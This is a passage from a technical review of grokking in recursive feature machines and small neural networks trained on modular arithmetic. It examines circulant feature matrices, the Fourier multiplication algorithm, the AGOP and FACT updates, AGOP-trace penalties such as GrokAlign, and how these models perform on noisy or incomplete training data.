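a constant plus a separate contribution from each digit. The contribution $u_\ell(a)$ is higher if the answer $\ell$ occurred in training with the first digit $a$, and $v_\ell(b)$ works the same way for the second digit.

On addition, this should make a fixed kernel score below the 1.6% that guessing would achieve. Each answer occurs exactly once in every row and every column of the table, so the model has never seen the right answer to an unseen question with either of that question's digits. With half the table used for training, about a quarter of the wrong answers have occurred with both digits, and these get higher outputs than the right answer. Any accuracy an RFM achieves beyond the fixed kernel's has to come from the re-weighting.

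### Eight flat rounds and a jump

Mallinar and colleagues ran RFMs for 30 rounds with the quadratic kernel $(x^\top M z)^2$, using the square root of the AGOP as the next $M$. They used no ridge regularisation, so training loss was zero and training accuracy was 100% in every round. For about the first eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed large and roughly constant. Then test loss fell and test accuracy rose sharply to 100%. The same happened in a run on addition modulo 59, where test loss began to fall around round ten.

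In 2023 Schaeffer and co-authors argued that many abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly only because accuracy is all-or-nothing, and that a continuous measure would show steady improvement. The kernel machine's test loss is continuous, but it was also flat at first. However, this loss averages over 61 outputs, only one of which belongs to the right answer, so changes in the other 60 could have hidden steady progress in that one. Mallinar and colleagues therefore plotted the loss on the correct output alone. It closely followed the total loss, staying flat for the same rounds and falling at the same time.

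The objection does apply when the amount of data varies instead of the number of rounds. Mallinar and colleagues trained RFMs to convergence on different fractions of the addition table modulo 97. Accuracy rose abruptly once the training set reached about 25% of the table, but the test loss fell gradually.

An RFM can also learn different tasks at different times. Mallinar and colleagues trained one RFM on both $a + b$ and $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 61, with an extra input indicating which sum to compute. Test accuracy jumped twice, once for each task.

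### Stripes in the learned matrix

The only thing that changes between rounds is $M$, so the explanation for the jump has to be there. For modulus 61, $M$ has 122 rows and columns and divides into four blocks of 61 by 61. Two blocks relate digits in the same position to each other, and the other two relate first digits to second digits. After training on addition or subtraction, the matrix has the form

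$$M = \begin{pmatrix} A & C^\top \\ C & A \end{pmatrix}.$$

The block $A$ contains almost no information about arithmetic. It has one value along its diagonal and another value everywhere else, so it treats all pairs of different digits alike. The block $C$ is striped. It is a circulant matrix, in which each row repeats the row above, shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front:

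$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its values are constant along wrapped diagonals, so the entry for digits $i$ and $j$ depends only on $j - i$. In the Hankel variant, the values are constant along anti-diagonals and depend on $i + j$. Mallinar and colleagues call both kinds circulant, and call a matrix made of such blocks block-circulant. They exclude two degenerate cases, the identity matrix and a matrix whose entries are all equal. The learned matrices are not low-rank, although a function that uses only four directions could solve the task.

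For multiplication and division, the learned matrices look like noise until one sorts their rows and columns by discrete logarithm, which reveals the same striped blocks. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, which cover every digit except 0. A digit's discrete logarithm is the exponent that produces it, so 2, 4, 3 and 1 have logarithms 1, 2, 3 and 4. Multiplying digits adds their logarithms, wrapping round at 4, so the sorting turns multiplication into addition. For example, $3 \times 4 = 12$, which is 2 modulo 5. The logarithms of 3 and 4 are 3 and 2, and their sum, 5, wraps round to 1, the logarithm of 2.

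The reordering follows from number theory, which leaves almost no freedom to pick an order that happens to produce stripes. Modulo 61, only 16 digits have powers that run through all the non-zero digits, and Mallinar and colleagues prove that if reordering by one of them reveals a circulant block, then reordering by any of them does.

### Two measures of hidden progress

If the stripes cause the jump, they should develop during the flat rounds. Mallinar and colleagues define two measures to check this.

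The first, circulant deviation, measures how far the off-diagonal block is from being perfectly striped. It sums the squared differences between each entry and the mean of its wrapped diagonal, then divides by the sum of the squares of all the entries. The matrix above scores 0. Changing its last entry from 3 to 0 makes the main diagonal 3, 3, 0, which has a mean of 2 and squared differences of 1, 1 and 4, so the deviation becomes $6/21$, or about 0.29. For multiplication and division, one has to sort the digits first.

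The second measure, AGOP alignment, is the cosine similarity between the matrix at a given round and the matrix at the end of the run. It requires no sorting and no knowledge of circulants.

Both measures began improving early. Circulant deviation fell almost linearly over the first ten rounds, while the test loss barely moved. The jump in accuracy therefore came at the end of a gradual change in the matrix.

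Neither measure could have predicted the jump, however, because both depend on knowledge available only afterwards. AGOP alignment requires the final matrix, and circulant deviation requires knowing that this matrix will have stripes and, for multiplication, that they appear only after sorting by discrete logarithm. Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge this and call the measures "a posteriori". A similar pattern could develop without anyone recognising it on a task whose solution nobody understood.

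A further experiment gives better evidence that the unfinished stripes are already useful. Mallinar and colleagues took the matrix from each round of an ordinary run on addition modulo 97 and made its pattern regular. They kept the first column of the off-diagonal block, filled the other columns with shifted copies of it, and replaced the diagonal blocks with a standard form. A new kernel machine fitted with the altered matrix had a lower test loss than the original and generalised in earlier rounds. The partly formed matrix therefore already contained enough information to solve the task, along with irregularities that the ordinary run took several more rounds to remove.

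### Random stripes are enough

The stripes could still be a by-product of learning, with something else in the matrix enabling the machine to add. To test this, Mallinar and colleagues removed feature learning. They filled the first column of $C$ with random numbers between 0 and 1, shifted it to produce the other columns, and used the resulting matrix to transform the inputs. Then they fitted an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine once, without computing an AGOP.

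This machine learned addition modulo 61 and, after sorting by discrete logarithm, multiplication modulo 61. It also outperformed RFMs that had to learn their stripes from the same amount of data. Random anti-diagonal stripes worked similarly well, so the values in the learned matrices don't seem to matter as long as they repeat along the stripes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the RFM, since whoever builds the random matrix already knows that the problem has this symmetry. But it shows that the difficulty lies in learning the features, because a standard kernel machine solves the task immediately once they have the right form. When the thesis *K-Inverse-RFM* gave wrong labels to between 2% and 32% of the training examples, the accuracy of RFMs fell steeply. Kernel machines with random circulant features did much better on the same noisy labels, so the noise mainly damages feature learning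 rather than the later regression. Drawing the training examples with replacement, which repeats some and leaves out others, also made RFMs less accurate, and random circulant features again recovered much of the lost accuracy.

### Why stripes help with subtraction modulo 3

A small example illustrates how such features make unseen questions easier. Take subtraction modulo 3, let $C$ be the circulant matrix shown earlier, with first row $(c_0, c_1, c_2) = (3, 1, 0)$, and set

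$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4I & C \\ C^\top & 4I \end{pmatrix}.$$

For two questions $x = (a, b)$ and $z = (a', b')$, the quantity that the quadratic kernel squares is

$$x^\top M z = 4 \times (\text{number of shared digits}) + c_{b' - a} + c_{b - a'} .$$

Only differences between digits appear in the formula, so adding the same number to all four digits leaves the kernel value unchanged. Now compare a question with itself. The value is $8 + 2c_{b-a}$, which depends only on $b - a$ and therefore only on the answer to the subtraction:

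| Questions | Answer | $x^\top M x$ | Kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 − 0, 1 − 1, 2 − 2 | 0 | 14 | 196 |
| 1 − 0, 2 − 1, 0 − 2 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 − 0, 0 − 1, 1 − 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Since $x^\top M x$ is the squared length of the re-weighted input, all the questions with the same answer have the same length. One training example, such as 2 − 1 = 1, therefore provides information about 1 − 0 and 0 − 2, although it shares no digit in the same position with either. An ordinary kernel also gives the same value when every digit shifts, but only because it gives every question the same length. With $M$ equal to the identity, all nine kernel values in the table would be 4. The two degenerate matrices fail for a similar reason. If $C$ were the identity, only the answer 0 would stand out, and if all its entries were equal, no answer would. (Nine questions are too few to demonstrate the learning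 itself.)

Anti-diagonal stripes help in a different way. If the entry of $C$ for digits $i$ and $j$ is $h_{i+j}$, the last two terms of $x^\top M z$ become $h_{a+b'} + h_{b+a'}$. The two subscripts are equal exactly when $a - b = a' - b'$, which means the two questions have the same answer. Suppose the values of $h$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. If the answers are the same, the sum is twice one random number, and its square averages $4/3$. If they differ, the sum is of two separate random numbers, and its square averages $7/6$. Any single comparison gives a small and noisy advantage, but the kernel machine can combine comparisons with many training examples. Modulo 61, a training set of half the table has about 30 examples of each answer.

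RFMs appear to learn this second kind of stripe. In the analysis by Tomàs and colleagues, the stripes follow anti-diagonals for subtraction and diagonals for addition. The argument for addition is the same as for subtraction, with the signs reversed.

### Stripes come from gaps in the table

Symmetry also explains where the learned values come from. Suppose an RFM is trained on the whole addition table. Adding one number to every first digit and another to every second digit only renames the answers in the table. The AGOP sums over all the outputs, so renaming them does not change it. The AGOP must therefore stay the same under every such pair of shifts, which is possible only if all the entries of $C$ are equal. So a complete table produces no stripes, and the differences between stripes must come from the gaps in the training data.

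Oddly, this means more training data can make an RFM worse, as Tomàs and colleagues found by experiment. They trained on every sum modulo 61 except the 61 doubles, such as 4 + 4, and tested on the doubles. The RFM got 0% of them right, despite training on more than 98% of the table. When they moved one randomly chosen training example into the test set, accuracy with the Gaussian kernel rose to 98%. With the quadratic kernel, accuracy reached 62% after they moved 100 examples and 91% after 200.

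The result depends on whether the training set stays the same when the two digits are swapped. Without the doubles, every training question $(a, b)$ has a partner $(b, a)$, and the learned matrix has one notable stripe in its off-diagonal block, which corresponds to this swap. In effect, the RFM has learned only that $a + b = b + a$, which doesn't help with a double because swapping its digits leaves it unchanged. Removing one random example leaves its partner unpaired and breaks the symmetry. When Tomàs and colleagues removed examples together with their partners, accuracy stayed near zero however many they removed.

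Tomàs and colleagues also intervened on the matrix directly, by starting an RFM from a matrix that encoded only the swap and training it on a random half of the table modulo 29. The RFM then answered an unseen question correctly exactly when its mirror image was in the training set. Without that starting matrix, an RFM trained on a random half normally reaches perfect accuracy. A starting matrix that encoded a different symmetry restored 100% accuracy on the held-out doubles. The matrix therefore determines which questions an RFM can answer, and changing the matrix changes them predictably. They leave a proof of these experimental findings to future work.

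The failed runs also show that both progress measures can indicate progress in a model that does not generalise. A single stripe is a perfect circulant, so circulant deviation can be close to zero in a model that gets every test question wrong. AGOP alignment is measured against the end point of the same run, so by definition it finishes at 1.

### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

Earlier studies concluded that networks solve modular addition with the Fourier multiplication algorithm, and Mallinar and colleagues argue that kernel machines with circulant features do the same. The algorithm represents digits as positions on a clock face. Modulo 61, digit $a$ corresponds to a hand turned $a/61$ of the way round. Turning the hand a further $b/61$ of the way round leaves it at $a + b$ modulo 61. Complex numbers are convenient for this because multiplying two numbers on the unit circle adds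 their angles.

A single clock would have to tell 61 closely spaced positions apart, so the algorithm uses several clocks running at different speeds. With $\omega = e^{-2\pi i/p}$, clock $k$ represents the digit $a$ by $\omega^{ka}$. The discrete Fourier transform of a one-hot digit is the list of these numbers for $k = 0, \dots, p-1$, up to a constant. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of each digit.
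2. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, which gives $\omega^{k(a+b)}$ on clock $k$.
3. Compare the result with every possible answer $\ell$ and add up the agreement over all the clocks.

The output for the answer $\ell$ is

$$y(\ell) = \frac1p \sum_{k=0}^{p-1} \omega^{k(a + b - \ell)} .$$

If $\ell$ is the right answer, every term is 1 and the output is 1. Otherwise the terms are spread evenly around the unit circle and sum to zero. For 1 + 2 modulo 3, the output for the answer 0 is $\tfrac13(1 + \omega^3 + \omega^6) = 1$, because $\omega^3 = 1$. The output for the answer 2 is $\tfrac13(1 + \omega + \omega^2) = 0$, and the output for the answer 1 is likewise zero.

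The connection with stripes comes from a standard fact about circulant matrices. Multiplying a vector by a circulant matrix is equivalent to taking the vector's Fourier transform, scaling each entry separately, and transforming back. A kernel that compares inputs through circulant blocks therefore compares them frequency by frequency. Mallinar and colleagues conjecture that this is how RFMs learn the task from part of the table.

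### What Theorem 5.1 proves

Their main theoretical result, Theorem 5.1, covers a much more limited case. It concerns subtraction and gives each output $\ell$ its own quadratic kernel, with the matrix

$$M_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & C^\ell \\ (C^\ell)^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $C$ is the circulant matrix that shifts a vector by one place. According to the theorem, if one fits these kernel machines to the complete table, their outputs are equivalent to those of the Fourier multiplication algorithm. The proof for addition is the same, with Hankel matrices in place of circulant ones.

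The theorem differs from the experiments in three ways. It uses all the data, while an RFM generalises from part of it. It uses a separate matrix for each of the $p$ outputs, while an RFM has a single matrix for all of them. Finally, the authors constructed the matrices by hand, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that an RFM would find them.

An RFM could not learn these matrices. Every diagonal entry of $M_\ell$ is zero, while the diagonal of an AGOP contains average squared gradients. These are all zero only if the output does not respond to small changes in any input at the training points, and then the whole AGOP is zero. Taking the square root of the AGOP does not change this. The stripes in the theorem also run along ordinary diagonals for subtraction and anti-diagonals for addition, the opposite of what RFMs appear to learn.

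The use of all the data also makes the equivalence less informative than it sounds. With the complete table there are no unseen questions, and any model that fits the table exactly gives the same answers as the algorithm. The theorem could add something only for inputs that are not one-hot, such as a first digit that is half 0 and half 1, and Mallinar and colleagues do conclude that the two methods agree there. But the last step of the proof drops a term. Writing $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two halves of the input, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the sums of their entries, the fitted kernel machine computes

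$$f_\ell(x) = x_1^\top C^{-\ell} x_2 + \frac{\lVert x_1\rVert^2 + \lVert x_2\rVert^2 - 2 s_1 s_2}{2(p+1)} .$$

The Fourier algorithm gives only the first term. The second term is zero for one-hot inputs, because both squared lengths and both sums are 1, so the theorem is exact on the table. The second term is not zero in general. With $p = 2$, $\ell = 0$, $x_1 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $x_2 = (1, 0)$, the algorithm gives $1/2$ and the kernel machine gives $5/12$. For $p = 61$ the denominator is 124, so the theorem is still approximately right for other inputs of ordinary size.

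Later papers have credited it with proving more than it does. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes it as a proof that RFMs learn block-circulant features that implement the Fourier algorithm. The evidence that RFMs learn such features is experimental, and it is still a conjecture that they then use the algorithm on unseen questions.

### Replacing the AGOP

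If the AGOP is the mechanism behind grokking in these machines, replacing it with another matrix should prevent or at least change grokking. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* tests such a replacement by running the same loop with an update based on FACT, its exact formula for a layer's weights at the end of training. Both versions ran for 75 rounds on addition modulo 61, with half the table as training data. Both generalised late, reached 100% test accuracy and learned block-circulant matrices, but the stripes in the two matrices had different values even though the training examples were the same.

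The simplest FACT update was unstable on modular arithmetic and often failed to converge. The update used instead combines each new matrix with the previous one by a kind of geometric average. This slows the change in the matrix by design, so the late rise and the circulant structure are informative, but the length of the delay in the FACT version means little.

The two updates are also less different than their derivations suggest. For kernels that depend on the inputs only through $x^\top M z$, such as the quadratic kernel, both matrices are weighted sums over pairs of training examples:

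$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, (\alpha_i^\top \alpha_j)\; M x_i x_j^\top M .$$

Here $\alpha_i$ contains the kernel machine's coefficients for example $i$, one for each output. Write the kernel as $k(x^\top M z)$, and let $q_{ij}$ be the derivative $k'$ at $x_i^\top M x_j$, which reflects how similar examples $i$ and $j$ are. The weight for FACT (after multiplying it by $M$, as the averaged update does) is $q_{ij}$ itself, which compares the two examples directly. The weight for the AGOP is

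$$w_{ij} = \frac1n \left( q_{1i}\,q_{1j} + q_{2i}\,q_{2j} + \dots + q_{ni}\,q_{nj} \right),$$

which compares them by way of every training example. At the end of a FACT run on modular arithmetic, the two sets of weights were nearly proportional, with a straight line accounting for 98.7% of the variance.

So the AGOP is not necessary for a kernel machine to grok. It is at most one of a family of updates that produce grokking, and random circulants provide useful stripes with no update at all. One could still defend the weaker claim that grokking in these machines comes from gradually re-weighting the inputs according to what the current fit depends on, since both the AGOP and FACT updates do that. However, FACT is derived from the condition that training with weight decay has reached a stationary point, and the paper that introduced FACT suggests that the AGOP works as a stand-in for it.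 On that interpretation, the underlying cause would be pressure towards small weights, a rival explanation of grokking. The experiments with RFMs cannot distinguish between these explanations because the two updates are so similar on this task.

### Rounds and training steps

Calling the jump in an RFM "grokking" assumes that its rounds correspond in some way to the steps of training a network. In a network, the delay can be measured against the time taken to fit the training data. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) reports that a small network trained on addition modulo 17 reached perfect training accuracy after about 400 steps and 90% test accuracy after about 10,500, a ratio of about 26. An RFM fits its training data in the first round, so it has no comparable ratio, and whether eight rounds is a long delay is subjective.

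A round also changes the model much more than a training step does. It solves a system of equations with one unknown per training example for each output, then replaces the entire feature matrix. The number of rounds depends on choices such as the power of the AGOP and the amount of ridge regularisation, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues had used to slow down the star experiment.

The other difference is the training loss, which is zero throughout in an RFM but normally stays positive in a network. A network can keep improving while its loss is almost flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with updates whose size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, training accuracy stayed at 100% and the training loss varied by less than 8%, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.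 But the loss was still positive, because it depends on the network's confidence as well as its answers, so the training examples continued to produce gradients.

A closer counterpart is a simulation in *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025). It confines a network to weights with exactly zero training loss and lets them drift towards a smaller norm. On modular addition, the simulated network generalised after about 1,000 steps. Like an RFM, it moves between perfect fits until it reaches one that generalises, but it does so by shrinking its weights, while the RFM re-weights its inputs.

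The rounds of an RFM are therefore best compared with the period after a network has memorised its training data. They show that a gradual change in features can suddenly raise test accuracy during that period, without any contribution from the training loss. They cannot be used to estimate how long the period should last, because nothing in an RFM corresponds to the speed at which gradient descent changes a network's features.

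## Neural networks on modular arithmetic: matches, interventions and mismatches

Grokking was first found in neural networks, so Mallinar and colleagues also ran their modular arithmetic experiments on small networks. On clean data, the networks learned the same kind of striped features as the RFMs, and they learned much faster when given such features in advance. But in later experiments with wrong labels or fewer distinct examples, RFMs did far worse than networks.

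### Stripes in a trained network

The networks follow a minimal design from *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), with one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = W_2\,(W_1 x)^2 ,$$

where the square applies to each hidden unit separately. Mallinar and colleagues used 1,024 hidden units, modulus 61, half the table as training data, and weight decay. Training accuracy reached 100% while test accuracy was still 0%, and then test accuracy rose rapidly to 100%. The whole run took 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. As in the RFM, the loss on the correct output fell at the same time as the total test loss.

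The first layer's NFM and the square root of the network's AGOP both had block-circulant stripes like those in the RFM's matrix, again after sorting the digits by discrete logarithm for multiplication and division. The Pearson correlation between the NFM and the square root of the AGOP was 0.955 for addition, 0.942 for subtraction, 0.924 for multiplication and 0.929 for division.

These correlations are weaker evidence that the stripes match than they seem, because the 122 diagonal entries, out of 14,884 in each matrix, can dominate the result if they are large. For example, two matrices with 1s on the diagonal, 0s elsewhere in the diagonal blocks, and unrelated random stripes with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.03 would still have a correlation of about 0.95. The real stripes may be much stronger, and both matrices are visibly striped, but a correlation over the off-diagonal blocks alone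 would be a better test of whether the stripes match.

Circulant deviation and AGOP alignment, the two measures of hidden progress, improved for five to ten epochs while the test loss stayed high. AGOP alignment rose almost linearly at first on all four operations. Circulant deviation improved early for multiplication and division but only after a delay for addition and subtraction, so the early growth of stripes is less consistent in networks than in RFMs. The training loss was also falling during these epochs, so the later jump cannot be attributed to the features alone.

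### Networks with stripes built into the inputs

Mallinar and colleagues tested whether stripes help a network generalise by multiplying the inputs by a random block-circulant matrix before training, as they had done for kernel machines. They used only 17.5% of the table, about 650 questions. On addition and multiplication, these networks reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, with little delay after fitting the training data. Networks with ordinary one-hot inputs had not reached 100% after 3,000 epochs.

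If the transformation is invertible, the network can still represent exactly the same functions, because its first layer can learn to undo the transformation, but some of those functions become easier to learn. For example, doubling an input doubles the gradient for its weights and halves the weight needed for a given effect, so both gradient descent and weight decay favour using it.

The experiment is good evidence that a preference for striped features removes most of the delay. It does not show whether the AGOP creates that preference in an ordinary network, because the experimenters supplied the stripes.

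### Penalising the trace of the AGOP

The other intervention adds the trace of the AGOP to the training loss as a penalty. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which for the AGOP is the average squared sensitivity of the network's output to each input, summed over all inputs. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 61, using 40% of the table and plain stochastic gradient descent. Without regularisation, the networks generalised poorly. With either weight decay or the AGOP penalty, they grokked and reached 100% test accuracy.

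The neural feature ansatz predicts this similarity. Weight decay on the first layer penalises the sum of its squared weights, which is the trace of the NFM:

$$\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(W_1^\top W_1) .$$

If the NFM is proportional to the AGOP, penalising the trace of one is equivalent to penalising the trace of the other. The experiments measured the NFM against the square root of the AGOP. If those two are proportional, the AGOP is proportional to the square of the NFM, and the penalties can differ. For example, an NFM with eigenvalues 2 and 2 has the same trace as one with eigenvalues 4 and 0, so weight decay penalises them equally. But the first has an AGOP with half the trace of the second, since 2² + 2² = 8 and 4² + 0² = 16, so the AGOP penalty favours the first.

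Mallinar and colleagues regard the result as further evidence that networks solve modular arithmetic by using the AGOP to learn features. But the penalty would resemble weight decay even if the ansatz were false. In this network, the Jacobian is

$$2\,W_1^\top \operatorname{diag}(W_1x)\, W_2^\top ,$$

which contains $W_1$ twice and $W_2$ once. Multiplying all the first-layer weights by 0.9 therefore multiplies the AGOP by $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, and halving the second-layer weights divides it by four. Any method that makes the weights smaller also lowers the penalty, whatever the relation between the two matrices.

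The penalty also acts only on the AGOP's overall size, measured by its trace, while the ansatz is mainly about its directions. Two AGOPs with the same trace can highlight completely different inputs. A more direct test would penalise sensitivity to particular directions, such as those that the stripes amplify, and check whether grokking stops.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that a one-layer transformer did not grok modular addition without some regularisation, which is also unsurprising. Regularisation isn't always required, though, since the original division run used no weight decay.

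### Alignment at each training point

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, arrived at the same penalty by a different route. Their method, GrokAlign, penalises the squared size of the Jacobian at each training point. Writing $J_{x_i}$ for the Jacobian at $x_i$, with one row per output, the average penalty is exactly the trace of the AGOP:

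$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert J_{x_i}\rVert_F^2 = \operatorname{tr} G(f) .$$

Computing every Jacobian in full would take a lot of compute, so GrokAlign estimates each one's squared size by multiplying the Jacobian by a random vector and taking the squared length of the product. This estimate is correct on average, and using one random vector per example worked best in the paper's tests.

The aim is normal alignment, which means that at every training point

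$$J_{x_i} = c_i\, x_i^\top$$

for some column $c_i$. Each row of the Jacobian is then a multiple of the input itself. Near a training image, the output changes when the whole image is scaled up or down, but small changes perpendicular to the image have no effect. Walker and colleagues compare such a model to a matched filter in radar, which detects a signal by comparing it with a stored template.

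Normal alignment is a condition on each point separately, so it cannot be determined from the AGOP, which averages over points. For example, $x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ have the same AGOP on the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. At both points, the gradient of $\tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ equals the input, so it is perfectly aligned, while the gradient of $x_1x_2$ is perpendicular to the input.

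The penalty encourages alignment because it removes sensitivity that doesn't contribute to the output. In a ReLU network without offsets, the output at $x$ equals $J_x x$. If $x = (1, 0)$ and the gradient is $(1, 5)$, the output is 1. The 5 makes the model very sensitive to the second input, but it is multiplied by 0, so shrinking it would not lower the loss on this example. Replacing the 5 with 0 leaves the output unchanged and reduces the squared size of the gradient from 26 to 1.

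Walker and colleagues prove that if the size of the Jacobian and offset is limited, the model with the lowest training loss is normal-aligned. The theorem requires the data to be "sparse", meaning that a normal-aligned model can change its loss on any one training example without changing its loss on the others.

This is an awkward basis for explaining generalisation, because a model that treats every example independently may learn nothing about unseen ones. The paper constructs a normal-aligned network with one hidden unit per training example, active only for that example. On modular addition, an unseen question shares at most one digit in the same position with any training question, which isn't enough to activate any unit. This network would therefore fit its training data perfectly and output zero for every unseen question.

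Perfect alignment is also incompatible with stripes, so a network that groks by learning stripes can move towards alignment but cannot reach it. In a normal-aligned model, the AGOP is a weighted sum of the matrices $x_i x_i^\top$, so on modular arithmetic its entry for first digit $a$ and second digit $b$ is zero whenever the question $(a, b)$ is missing from the training set. If a random half of the table is missing, about half the entries in the off-diagonal block are zeros in scattered positions, which rules out constant stripes.

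### The speed-ups and their controls

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Walker and colleagues compared GrokAlign with ordinary training and two other methods for speeding up grokking: Grokfast, which amplifies certain signals in the gradients, and OrthoGrad, which changes the direction of the gradients to discourage lowering the loss without generalising. They trained fully connected networks from ten random starts on each task and recorded the average number of epochs to grokking:

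| Task | Ordinary training | Grokfast | OrthoGrad | GrokAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 148 | 148 | 59 (2 runs of 10) | 97 |
| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 1,629 (9 runs of 10) | 242 | 101 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy loss | 2,070 | 2,230 | 2,570 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared loss | 7,630 | 7,300 (1 run of 10) | Never | 1,170 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 251 | Never | 166 |

GrokAlign grokked in every run, and its improvement over ordinary training was statistically significant on every task ($p < 0.0001$). All methods used the same weight decay on a given task. Grokfast's settings were chosen using one random start, while several penalty strengths were tried for GrokAlign.

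Keeping weight decay equal rules out a difference in weight decay as the explanation, but GrokAlign's networks still have more regularisation in total because it adds its own penalty. If the AGOP penalty acts much like weight decay, a fairer comparison would also include a control with stronger weight decay, which the table doesn't have.

The XOR result depends partly on the definition of grokking. Each example has 40,000 inputs. The first two are −1 or 1, and their product is the label. The rest are irrelevant and take random values of −0.05 or 0.05. A network counted as having grokked only when it exceeded 95% accuracy both on ordinary test examples and on examples with noise added to the irrelevant inputs. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, four times the size of those inputs. Since the penalty directly reduces sensitivity to small changes, some of the drop from 148 epochs to 97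 may come from networks becoming robust to noise sooner rather than generalising sooner.

An earlier paper, *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), supports that reading. It found that on the same kind of XOR data, a network with only weight decay generalised first and became robust later, and that the penalty shortened the delay before robustness. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss, training with GrokAlign needed 7.56 times fewer steps to reach 85% test accuracy and took less time overall, despite the extra computation. With squared loss it needed only 1.69 times fewer steps, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the settings.

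Walker and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention in the 2025 paper. They trained a network on MNIST with large starting weights and used the penalty to hold the average size of its Jacobian near 5 instead of shrinking it. The network did not grok. Together with the speed-ups, this is good evidence that a network's overall sensitivity to its inputs affects when it groks. These experiments controlled only the Jacobian's size, so they don't show that the directions in the AGOP matter.

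### Transformers that grok

Nobody appears to have published an AGOP for a transformer that groks, although grokking was first observed in transformers. Walker and colleagues came closest by measuring centroid alignment, a weaker form of normal alignment. They sum the rows of the Jacobian at a training example and take the cosine of the angle between that sum and the input. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, alignment rose along with test accuracy. The training set-up came from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which a transformer trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113 generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

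Centroid alignment is one number per example, so it cannot show whether the transformer has striped features or whether its weights follow the ansatz. The transformer's input here also consists of embeddings, the lists of numbers a transformer uses to represent its input symbols, rather than the one-hot digits themselves.

In the 2025 version of the experiment, alignment followed test accuracy less clearly than in other networks, and GrokAlign did not make the transformer grok sooner. It did help when the researchers froze the embedding and unembedding matrices, which convert symbols into embeddings and the final embedding into an answer. Walker and colleagues suggest that a transformer needs to adjust these matrices to learn the Fourier algorithm, and that GrokAlign's penalty favours a different solution.

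A simpler possibility is that a transformer lowers the penalty without learning anything useful. If its embeddings double in size and the next layer's weights halve, the function from digits to answers stays the same, but the Jacobian with respect to the embeddings halves. Keeping the embeddings fixed prevents this. Weight decay would limit it too, and nobody has tested whether this rescaling matters in practice.

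One could instead compute the AGOP with respect to the one-hot digits, but the ansatz would need adapting. A transformer uses the same embedding matrix for both digits, so for modulus 113 its NFM has 113 rows, while the AGOP for a pair of digits has 226. Summing the gradient outer products over the two positions, as Beaglehole and colleagues did for image patches, would make the sizes match. But it would also discard the blocks that relate first digits to second digits, where the stripes appeared in RFMs and fully connected networks.

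### RFMs on imperfect data

RFMs matched fully connected networks on clean tables in which each training question appears once. Gil Pasternak's UC San Diego master's thesis, *K-Inverse-RFM*, compared the two on imperfect data. The networks had two hidden layers with quadratic activations, and the tasks were modular arithmetic and finding greatest common divisors.

The networks' test accuracy stayed above 80% with wrong labels on up to 32% of the training examples. At 32% noise, the RFMs' accuracy was 68 percentage points lower.

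To find the cause, Pasternak took the outputs of the first hidden layer from a network trained with 16% noise and fitted an ordinary Laplace kernel machine to them. The kernel machine reached nearly perfect accuracy at every noise level, better than the network. Features from a network trained with 32% noise worked less well, but the kernel machine using them still beat the RFM by a wide margin. As with random circulant features, better features removed much of the harm from the noise.

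A network's features can improve even while its test accuracy falls. In runs of 850 epochs with 32% noise, test accuracy eventually declined as the networks overfitted, but kernel machines fitted to their first-layer outputs kept improving. Test accuracy is therefore a poor measure of feature quality on noisy data, as it is during the flat period before grokking.

Drawing training examples with replacement made RFMs less accurate but hardly affected the networks. Pasternak also varied the weight of questions whose numbers, or whose answer, were divisible by 3, and the networks did worse only when questions with answers divisible by 3 were removed entirely. In a follow-up experiment, RFM accuracy depended almost linearly on the number of distinct questions, and removing duplicates made almost no difference. Drawing as many examples as there are questions, with replacement, misses about 37%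 of the questions on average. This difference between RFMs and networks therefore comes mostly from how many examples an RFM needs, and much less from imbalance.

The thesis also tried seven systematic ways of excluding questions, such as leaving out all odd numbers or all numbers above 50. On multiplication, networks beat RFMs in six of the seven. The exception kept only pairs of equal numbers, which left at most 61 questions to learn from.

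An RFM's accuracy can suffer because of which examples are held out of training, as well as how many. The symmetry failure that Tomàs and colleagues found on addition also occurs on multiplication. When the questions they held out left the training set symmetric, an RFM with a Gaussian kernel got all of them wrong. Moving ten random training examples to the test set raised the RFM's accuracy to 13%, and moving twenty raised it to 98%.

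A denser encoding of numbers produced the smallest gap. Pasternak recorded each number's remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7, instead of using 61 positions per number. The number 17, for example, becomes 2, 2 and 3. By the Chinese remainder theorem, these three remainders identify every number from 0 to 104. The encoding reduces the input from 122 positions to 42. Both kinds of model did badly on several tasks and reached their best accuracy in the first or second round or epoch. Networks were still ahead, particularly on addition and subtraction with larger sets of remainders. On multiplication, a kernel machine fitted to the network's first-layer outputs did worse than the network, so first-layer features did not explain the whole gap on that task.

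### The K-inverse change to the labels

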